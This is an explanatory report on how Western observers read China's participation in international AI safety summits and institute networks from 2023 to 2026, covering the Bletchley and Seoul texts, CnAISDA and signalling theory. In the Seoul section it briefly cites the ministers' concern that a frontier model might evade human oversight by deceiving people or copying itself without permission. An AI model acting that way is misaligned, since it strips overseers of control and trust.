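# Western readings of China's participation in AI safety summits and institute networks

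## The summits, the institutes and what is in dispute

Since November 2023, governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), which at first focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems. China has taken part from the start, but unevenly. Its government signed the declaration of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England. It sent representatives to the second, in Seoul, but signed nothing there. In February 2025 it signed the statement of the Paris summit. On the sidelines of that summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

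Western observers mostly agree on these facts but draw opposite conclusions from them. Some see a government that has come to worry about catastrophic risk (very large-scale harm from AI, such as help with mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control over AI systems). Others see a government that wants to be present wherever rules for AI might be made but has little intention of acting on the risks. Which reading is right matters outside China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls China the key competitor of the United States in advanced AI. He argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the safeguards China builds into its frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) will affect safety around the world.

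### The summit series

| Summit | Dates | Host | China's government and the main statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Signed |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Attended, did not sign |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Signed |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | Endorsed |
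| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come |

The subject of the meetings has changed along with their names. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described Paris as a turn from an exclusive focus on safety towards AI adoption. The New Delhi text, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted, is based on principles of inclusive and human-centric development, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced that the Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva. A Chinese signature in 2026 therefore endorses a different agenda from one in 2023, and counting signatures would mislead.

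No permanent organisation runs the summit series. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that it still depends on informal governance, an improvised secretariat and agendas set by each host. The host also chooses whom to invite. Britain invited China to Bletchley despite fierce opposition, and another host might not have.

All the summit declarations are non-binding. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is drafting a definition of such texts. The chair of its drafting committee explained in June 2026 that a non-legally binding agreement "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law and has no other binding effect there. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) noted that the words "as such" leave room for some legal effects, since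 an agreement of this kind may help lawyers interpret a treaty or take on force within a participant's own legal system. Both possibilities are remote for the AI summit declarations. A state that signs one and then does nothing breaks no law and faces no penalty beyond some embarrassment, which depends on others noticing.

Sheehan made the same point about Bletchley. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and China had other reasons to attend, since its officials had repeatedly said they feared being excluded from international AI governance.

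### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests or coordinates work on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes three main parts of the institutes' work. They test companies' models for dangerous abilities, for example in biology or cyberattack. They do research, including on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a given system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. They also deal with their counterparts abroad. Testing is the expensive part because it takes skilled staff, and it also requires the companies' cooperation. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees.

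Later institutes vary in structure and focus. By the Paris summit ten jurisdictions had one, and Canada, France and India had each divided the work among several existing organisations instead of founding a new agency. CnAISDA is also organised this way, so its structure alone is poor evidence of bad faith. The institutes also focus on different dangers. Singer and colleagues observed that neither France nor India, when announcing its institute, mentioned that advanced systems might be hard to control. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some institutes formed an international network in 2024, without China.

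### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single common word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which are different problems in engineering. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this anquan is not that anquan"), distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings through failure, poor design or foreseeable misuse, while security concerns the harm that outside threats, such as attackers, may do to the system. A car's perception software, for example, may endanger pedestrians because it performs badly in fog, and may also be open to remote attack. Chinese documents call both an anquan risk. The British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" is also nearly lost in Chinese translation.

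Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to keep anquan for safety and use anbao for security. The proposal is meant to help Chinese colleagues who misunderstand one another in review meetings and requirements documents, which suggests that the ambiguity is an ordinary nuisance in Chinese rather than something devised for foreign audiences.

In politics, anquan also covers national security and the control of information. In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party called for a system to oversee AI anquan. The clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though exactly which ones remained unclear. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released standards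 for AI anquan that list 31 main risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reported that violations of "core socialist values", including the undermining of national unity, come first on the list. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

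A promise to "ensure AI anquan" means very little until the context shows whether anquan means safety or security. Balancing development against anquan is one of President Xi Jinping's core messages, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) pointed out, and Chinese policy advisers often quote an old party line that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. On that view, building AI faster itself contributes to anquan.

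### Three readings of the record

The engagement reading is that China's participation reflects real concern about AI risk and a willingness to act on it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a recent case for this reading. It collects Chinese statements on AI risk, including Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The collection is impressive for the seniority of its sources and the consistency of what they say. But apart from the founding of CnAISDA, nearly everything in it is a speech, a statement or a signature, and sceptics discount these.

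On the presence reading, China takes part for status, influence or information, with little intention to act on the risks. Singer and colleagues hold a mild version of it. They think the scholars behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried, and that the government backs them chiefly to take part in global discussions. The China Media Project's scepticism fits the label less well. Its researcher Alex Colville argues that Beijing means what it says about AI anquan and puts political control first, so Western analysts are wrong to see a convergence of views. A government could be sincere in that sense and still do nothing about loss of control.

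The narrower exclusion explanation is that some Chinese absences reflect who was invited, and so are weak evidence of China's attitude. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, recorded three private guesses about why China was missing when the international network first met: the Chinese bureaucracy had been too slow to set up an institute, the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials held back an announcement for fear of naming an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not say which was right. The exclusion explanation is compatible with the other two, since organisers could leave China out whether its government was sincere or cynical.

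Each reading leads one to expect different things.

| Evidence | Engagement reading | Presence reading | Exclusion explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | China signs when invited, even where a text asks something of it | China signs when a text costs nothing and the audience is large | Gaps in the record match the guest lists |
| Rank of delegates | People who can carry decisions home, at technical meetings as well as grand ones | Rank rises and falls with the prestige of the event | No prediction unless the host limits the level |
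| Staff and money | A body with its own testers and budget | A body with distinguished speakers and few testers | No prediction |
| Action at home | Tests of frontier models, enforceable rules, companies that keep their pledges | Little action, or rules aimed at other risks | No prediction |

Signatures barely separate the first two columns, because the summit texts have required so little of signatories. Rank does not help much either. Wu Zhaohui, who led China's delegation to Bletchley, was a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher, so his presence fit either a diplomatic appearance or a working one. Staff and money are better evidence, and action at home is the best. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025 by the same authors as the CnAISDA study, names Chinese developers' compliance with their own safety commitments as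 a key indicator. It adds that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence of official concern than its work abroad.

Some evidence falls between talk and action. The second version of China's national framework on AI safety covers catastrophic risks in more depth than the first and recommends a system for assessing AI safety (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Publishing that recommendation goes further than a summit speech but falls well short of setting up a laboratory that tests models. Inaction is also ambiguous. A government may fear a risk but delay dealing with it because it fears falling behind a rival more. Compliance with the pledges companies made at Seoul has also been patchy worldwide, so poor compliance by Chinese companies would show little about China in particular.

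### Whose motives?

Talk of what "China" wants obscures the fact that its party leaders, ministries, scholars and companies may want different things. According to Sheehan, parts of the state compete for control of AI policy, and senior academics have a stronger voice in it than their American peers do. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly argues that not all policy comes from Xi, and that the party-state pressures Chinese companies but does not fully control them. Motives also differ over CnAISDA, which gives scholars a platform for a worry they have voiced for years and, in the judgement of Singer and colleagues, gives the leadership a way into important conversations.

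The China Media Project would put less weight on these differences, since the party's goals limit every company and scientist in the country. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standards that rank socialist values first. That is a fair reason not to treat a scientist's speech as state policy, but it does not show that the scientist is insincere.

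### How much a signature can prove

Political scientists call acts that reveal intentions "costly signals". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. It distinguishes four kinds. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building test facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it bears up front and may recover over time, such as investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. A summit declaration is a signal of the first kind, and a weak one when its wording is too loose for anyone to tell whether a signatory has broken it.

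A small calculation shows why cost matters. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a state is sincere about AI risk or insincere. A sincere state would sign a given declaration with probability 0.9. An insincere one would sign with probability 0.8, because signing is free and staying away looks bad. The state signs. By Bayes' rule the probability that it is sincere is now

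(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The observer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the state takes a costly step, such as paying for a testing laboratory with power to demand access to companies' models. Only half of sincere states would go that far (0.5), and one in ten insincere ones (0.1). Starting again from even odds, the probability of sincerity rises to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 83%.

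Additional signatures raise the observer's estimate slowly. Three signatures, each as informative as the first and independent of the others, would bring it only to about 59%. Real signatures are hardly independent, since a state that has signed once has reason to keep signing.

Under the same invented numbers, a refusal is stronger evidence about sincerity than a signature is. A sincere state declines with probability 0.1 and an insincere one with probability 0.2, so a refusal cuts the probability of sincerity from 50% to about 33%. But if the organisers never offered the state the text, it could not have signed whether or not it was sincere, so the probability stays at 50%.

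## China signs the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

### The invitation and its critics

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, began preparing the first summit in the summer of 2023 without having decided whether to invite China. In July, The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) reported that he faced calls to do so. On 10 August he named two representatives to organise the meeting, but a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), still listed China's participation among the open questions.

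Britain invited China to the summit during a spying row. The government justified the invitation by China's standing as a technology superpower, according to AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, but relations had soured over a series of security disputes, including the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported Beijing's denial and criticised Sunak for "flip-flopping" over whether to invite China.

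The loudest objection came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, who asked him on 26 October, six days before the summit opened, to withdraw China's invitation. In her letter, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she said that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a meeting. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that she also thought the guest list should have reflected the worries that led Britain to strip Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, out of its 5G network. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the Conservative Party, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

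Unlike some other Conservative critics of Beijing, Bob Seely, a member of the foreign affairs committee, told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was broadly good news. He saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started.

Sunak answered in a speech the same day that no serious strategy for AI was possible without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". He admitted that he could not be sure China would attend, although it had accepted the invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that this uncertainty arose because the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in mid-October and Beijing seemed to be keeping open the option of a late withdrawal.

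The London think tank also said Britain wanted a Chinese delegation to give the summit more weight and help Britain claim a role in governing AI. Several leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies were going to miss the event. British policy allowed the invitation. The government's 2023 foreign policy review had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" but left room for constructive relations.

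### Beijing's programme and Wu's delegation

China had issued its own text on AI governance before it came to the summit. On 18 October, the day after the United States announced new chip controls, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for the initiative to be circulated as a General Assembly document in Zhang (2023), *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

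The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) calls for risk-based testing and assessment, for joint work against misuse by terrorists, and for developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Much of the rest concerns power between states. China wants equal rights for all countries to develop AI, open-source access to the technology, a larger voice for developing countries, and UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chatham House read the objection to coercive measures as an indirect reference to the chip controls.

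Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who led the delegation, had predicted in a keynote at a Beijing conference that summer that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution" and change labour, production and business models. CSIS has translated the keynote as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Henshall and Gordon (2023) recounted in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Wu spoke at the opening plenary at Bletchley, where he shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

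His speech drew heavily on the Initiative. According to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, the delegation urged countries to strengthen the management of technological risk, give equal weight to development and security, and raise the representation of developing countries. The delegation also promoted three of Xi's broader foreign policy initiatives, which have little to do with AI. Xinhua did not mention chips. Accounts from outside mainland China emphasized other parts of the speech. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, put human control in its headline. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, highlighted a call for collaboration against unintended harms from frontier models. How worried Wu seemed could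 depend a good deal on which report someone read.

Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also had a working role, chairing the first-day roundtable on unpredictable advances in frontier AI. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries discussed with the chairs, his group called for rigorous testing in secure conditions and warned that nobody can withdraw an open-access model with dangerous capabilities after its release. Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, meanwhile, quotes Wu asking governments to make AI available to the public "on open source terms". The summary records a discussion, so it may not give Zeng's own opinion exactly, but the contrast shows that the Chinese participants did not all present the same position.

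Zeng went further in public, saying that every country should have something like an AI safety institute and that the institutes should work together in a network. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* treated his plea as a bad sign, because he was still lobbying for cooperation after the governments had signed a declaration about it.

### What the governments signed

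*AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reported that negotiators had agreed the Bletchley Declaration before the summit opened. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it on the first day, and New Zealand joined a year later.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agree that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They trace the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that do not do what people want, and are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They add that nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which makes the risks hard to predict.

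China's own Initiative mentions "unpredictable risks" and human control but not catastrophe, and it does not single out frontier models. By signing the Declaration, Beijing accepted a description of the danger that it had left out of the Initiative two weeks earlier. This is probably the best evidence in the text for the engagement reading. The Declaration does not mention open-source release, exclusive groups or coercive trade measures, so China signed without getting its main complaints into the document.

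The signatories also resolve to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The word "inclusive" suited China, whose officials feared that others would write the rules without them. But under the same sentence, the network encompasses "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration", and diplomats use "plurilateral" for an arrangement among a limited group. Governments that later formed a network of institutes without China could therefore say that they had kept to the declaration's wording, though Chinese officials had some reason to feel that excluding China went against its spirit.

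The Declaration requires very little action. It sets no capability threshold at which developers must stop, does not oblige governments to test models or open their laboratories to others, and provides no money. It does not cover military AI. The only date it mentions is 2024, when the governments hope to meet again. The governments say that developers of powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only "encourage" them to be transparent about their plans. The text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and the governments twice allow that approaches may vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

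Some of this vagueness came from inviting such a wide range of participants. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs the following week that the organisers "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Truss's prediction that China would not abide by what it signed is almost impossible to test, because a government can honour most of the Declaration by continuing to talk.

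### The second day

Press reports conflicted on whether China took part in the second day. Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin wrote that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to that day. On the day, Reuters reported that China was not included in the talks or on the list of countries that had agreed to work together on testing AI models. On 3 November, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* added that Britain had not listed him among the participants and that he was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

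The documents and Clifford's evidence clear up most of the confusion by showing that two meetings ran at once. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a programme published on 16 October, already provided for a small meeting of governments, companies and experts under Sunak and, "in parallel", a meeting of international counterparts under the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Clifford told MPs that Britain had invited ministers from all 28 countries to Donelan's meeting and that China "participated fully". Sunak's meeting was for "like-minded" governments only.

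| Session or text | Open to | China |
|---|---|---|
| First-day plenary and roundtables | All delegations | Took part |
| Bletchley Declaration | All governments attending | Signed |
| Second-day ministerial meeting under Donelan | All governments attending | Invited and took part |
| Plan for a "State of the Science" report | All governments attending | Supported |
| Second-day meeting under Sunak | "Like-minded" governments and AI companies | Not invited |
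| Statement on safety testing | Participants in Sunak's meeting | Not a party |

Ministers at Donelan's meeting backed a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded that every country in attendance welcomed the report. China's most specific task after the summit was to nominate an expert to the report's advisory panel, as the summaries of the second day's roundtables in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) asked of all participating governments.

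The statement on testing came from the other meeting. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten governments, the European Union and a group of companies, none of them Chinese, acknowledge that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outside experts evaluate frontier models. The tests should cover national security and other serious risks, and take place before and after a model's release. The governments also plan to develop shared methods and exchange staff. This statement is also not binding, and Clifford said that in theory the parties could "walk away from it tomorrow".

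At least one participant wrote that China had promised a good deal more than it had. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited Britain with enticing China, Brazil, India and Indonesia "to sign the joint commitment on predeployment testing". None of the four appears in the official statement on testing. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, had chaired a roundtable at the summit and attended its closing session, and he wrote that Carnegie had argued for such a commitment.

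China's absence from the testing statement was Britain's decision, and treating it as a Chinese refusal is the opposite mistake. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford what disagreement had kept China from signing. Clifford replied that there had been none, and that Britain had decided early on that it would never be appropriate to have that conversation with China. One reason he gave was that the testing would be intrusive, and suited governments with aligned values and a long record of security cooperation. The other was jurisdiction, since Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. Bell pointed out that this could change, which would leave only the argument from trust.

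Clifford had helped to run the summit and had reason to present it as harmonious. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, although it could have said that China had not been asked. Still, the list of signatories supports Clifford's account. Eighteen of the 29 original signatories of the Declaration, counting the European Union as one, are missing from the testing statement, including India, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. The Dutch absence, for example, probably doesn't mean that the Dutch government opposes safety testing. The exclusion explanation fits this case better than either of its rivals. It is unknown whether China would have signed if asked. Clifford doubted that China would ever come under the same testing regime, but he hoped that standards might converge.

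### How observers read the signature

Some analysts saw the signing as a chance for Washington and Beijing to cooperate. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called it "very significant" because the two biggest technology powers had put their differences aside, and thought cooperation on AI regulation was "low-hanging fruit" for a meeting between Xi and President Biden expected that month. Sim reported his view in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* and noted that the two countries had last signed an international agreement together in 2018, on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Unlike the Declaration, that agreement is a binding treaty. Horsfall, writing just after Xi's visit to the United States, still described relations between China and the West as cold. Ghiasy was right that the two governments could discuss AI, but the Declaration gave little evidence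 that they would limit anything.

A larger group defended Britain's decision to invite China without making strong claims for the declaration's text. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), credited Britain with creating a continuing forum instead of replicating one like the G7. Horsfall conceded that Truss "may well" be right about compliance but still thought the invitation correct, because nobody could solve such problems without China. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, called the invitation a "politically challenging but ultimately correct decision".

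These judgements about British policy do not depend on China being sincere, and a supporter of the presence reading could accept them all. Trager's claim about a lasting forum has held up in part. China attended the next summits. British and Chinese officials also held a government dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025, with the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department as co-chair, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

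A fair amount of evidence supports the argument that China gained status without conceding anything. The delegation used the summit to promote the Initiative, and the British chair's summary mentioned it alongside plans from South Korea and the African Union. Chinese state media also took advantage of the event. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) quoted a Chinese legal scholar as saying that China could speak for developing countries and offer them an alternative to Western regulation.

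But the gain was limited, since Britain kept Wu out of the second day's photographs, and another expert in the same Global Times article complained of a "small circle" of American allies working against China. The status argument also doesn't settle China's motive, because a government that was truly alarmed by AI would want credit for attending too. The negotiations were private, so Beijing may have asked for weaker language on catastrophe and failed to get it. If it didn't ask, that would suggest it cared about more than appearances.

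Seely's fear that China would learn and then go its own way is more concrete, and the summit's design addressed part of it. Companies and governments discussed access to models for national security testing in Sunak's meeting, which China did not attend. The first day was less guarded. Clifford said that each roundtable opened with a presentation of emerging work by Britain's new institute, and the subjects that day included misuse of AI in biology and cyberattack. Chinese delegates could have learned something about how Britain tests models, but probably not much, because the British team was only months old and an official told the same committee that much of its work had not yet been peer reviewed.

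### Did Bletchley strengthen the worried scholars?

Another argument for the invitation is that it helped people in China who already feared advanced AI, including scholars who later built CnAISDA. Researchers who warn about loss of control have a stronger case once their government has signed a text that treats the danger as real. This fits Singer's report that concern about catastrophic risk had grown in China's AI community since Bletchley, that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised the summit, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of human control.

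*首个全球性AI声明* (roughly, "first global AI statement"), published on Huanqiu, a large state-run news site, reported to Chinese readers that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. It also reported that the Declaration draws particular attention to language models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Declaration names no company, and the article could have left Chinese readers thinking that the danger was mainly American.

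It is harder to establish whether Bletchley caused the change. Zeng was arguing for rigorous testing at the summit itself, and the Initiative had already called for human control and risk-based testing, so some of the concern predated the summit. AI systems also improved quickly in the following year, which could have alarmed Chinese scientists regardless of diplomacy. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, cited China's signing of the declaration together with the Initiative when describing how China deals with future AI risks, but she was writing in English and so largely for foreigners. A Chinese policy document that traced a domestic safety measure to Bletchley would be much better evidence, but Singer cites none.

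## China attends the Seoul summit but its government signs nothing, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, a smaller event than Bletchley, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) noted that the organisers billed it as a "mini summit", with an online session for leaders on the first day and an in-person meeting of ministers on the second. But it produced more documents than Bletchley, and commentators have often failed to distinguish between these documents. China's government signed none of them, though it had the chance to sign only some.

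### The documents and their signatories

| Document | Date | Adopted by | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | Not invited |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May | The same leaders | Not invited |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | Zhipu AI signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the European Union | Attended, did not sign |

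The Declaration sets out general aims under the headings of safety, innovation and inclusivity. In its annex, the same governments say they want their AI safety institutes to work together as a network. The Ministerial Statement describes the dangers of frontier AI in more detail.

Only companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) explains that each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models, was the only Chinese signatory in May, and its signature did not commit the Chinese state. Fourteen South Korean and international companies also signed a Seoul AI Business Pledge, which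 Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024) described as a similar set of promises.

### Which sessions China could attend

On the eve of the summit, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024) reported that the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7, Singapore and Australia to the online session, but not China's leader. Beijing had confirmed that it would send an official to the ministers' session.

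A South Korean presidential official, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, said the invitation "was discussed mainly among those who attended last year's summit". China attended that summit too, so the explanation makes sense only if the official meant the closed meeting that Sunak held for "like-minded" governments on the second day at Bletchley. The ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration are the same ten in the testing statement that the UK government published after that meeting, and the Seoul annex acknowledges the earlier statement by name. South Korea took over a guest list that Britain had drawn up in 2023, so China's absence from the Declaration reveals nothing new about Beijing.

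A government could join the documents of the leaders' session without attending it. Australia took part "only in the outcome document", according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but Australia had been invited.

*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the 19 governments that were the main participants in the ministers' sessions on the summit's second day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that China joined that day's discussions on AI safety and brought people from its universities, civil society and leading companies. It does not explain why China's government did not sign.

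The official list of participants in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes 20 governments, all of which except China signed the Ministerial Statement. Eight governments not on the list, including Chile, Kenya and the Netherlands, also signed. Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, and neither is on the list.

The hosts probably offered China the Ministerial Statement to sign, though none of these records shows that they did. They collected signatures widely, including some from governments missing from their own list, and in its release Britain looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". Unlike the testing statement at Bletchley, the Ministerial Statement also came out of a session that China attended.

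The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reported that Chinese representatives and companies "signed ministerial and business statements", but the official lists contradict the claim about the ministerial statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) correctly reported on the day that China was present but not part of the agreements.

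### How the wording changed after Bletchley

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three government texts. They differ from the declaration China had signed in November in several ways that Beijing might have cared about.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration and annex | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
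|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic values | Absent | "protect and promote democratic values" | Absent |
| Human rights | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| G7 processes | Absent | Support for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct | Absent |
| Worst harms | "serious, even catastrophic" | No specific harm | "severe risks", with examples |
| Risk thresholds | Absent | A nod to the companies' commitments | Governments plan to help identify them |
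| Cooperation between institutes | "internationally inclusive network" of research | Network "among key partners" | Partnerships between institutes "or other relevant institutions" |

None of the texts uses the phrase "like-minded", though "key partners" in the annex comes close. The Hiroshima code is a set of guidelines for AI developers from a G7 process that China is not part of. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea also spoke about AI's importance in the democratic system at the leaders' session, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. Beijing would probably have balked at a text that promoted democratic values and a G7 code, but all of this language is in the documents that China had no opportunity to sign.

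The ministers' text has none of it. It refers to human rights, but so did the Bletchley text, which China accepted. Several other passages ought to have suited Beijing. The ministers stress "multilateral discussion", cite a UN Security Council resolution and the UN's development goals, and want developing countries to take part in governing AI. Freshfields observed that the signatories to most of the Seoul texts were generally Western-allied democracies. That is true of the Seoul Declaration but much less so of the Ministerial Statement, which Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda signed.

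If something in the Ministerial Statement deterred China, it was more likely the part about frontier models. The ministers name two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers plan to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hope to have proposals before the next summit in France. Their institutes are to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and collaborate on testing guidelines.

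In the Ministerial Statement, ministers recognise their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, where those models could pose severe risks. This closely follows the testing statement from Sunak's closed meeting six months earlier, in which governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Clifford had told MPs that testing was never an appropriate subject to discuss with China, but the Seoul text included a milder version of the same idea and was open to a much wider group. The Ministerial Statement also lacks the Bletchley passage in which governments recognised that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances".

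Even so, signing would have required little of China. According to the British press release, the ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds, but the text itself sets out only a plan to identify them and an "ambition" to develop proposals. The evaluations have to be "external", but the text does not require foreigners to carry them out, so a Chinese state laboratory could have tested Chinese models.

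### The military AI summit in September

Four months later, on 9 and 10 September 2024, South Korea hosted another AI summit in Seoul, again with Britain among the co-hosts, and China did not endorse its main document either. This was the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series that began in The Hague in 2023. Sixty-one states supported the final document, the "Blueprint for Action", according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, while more than 90 sent representatives.

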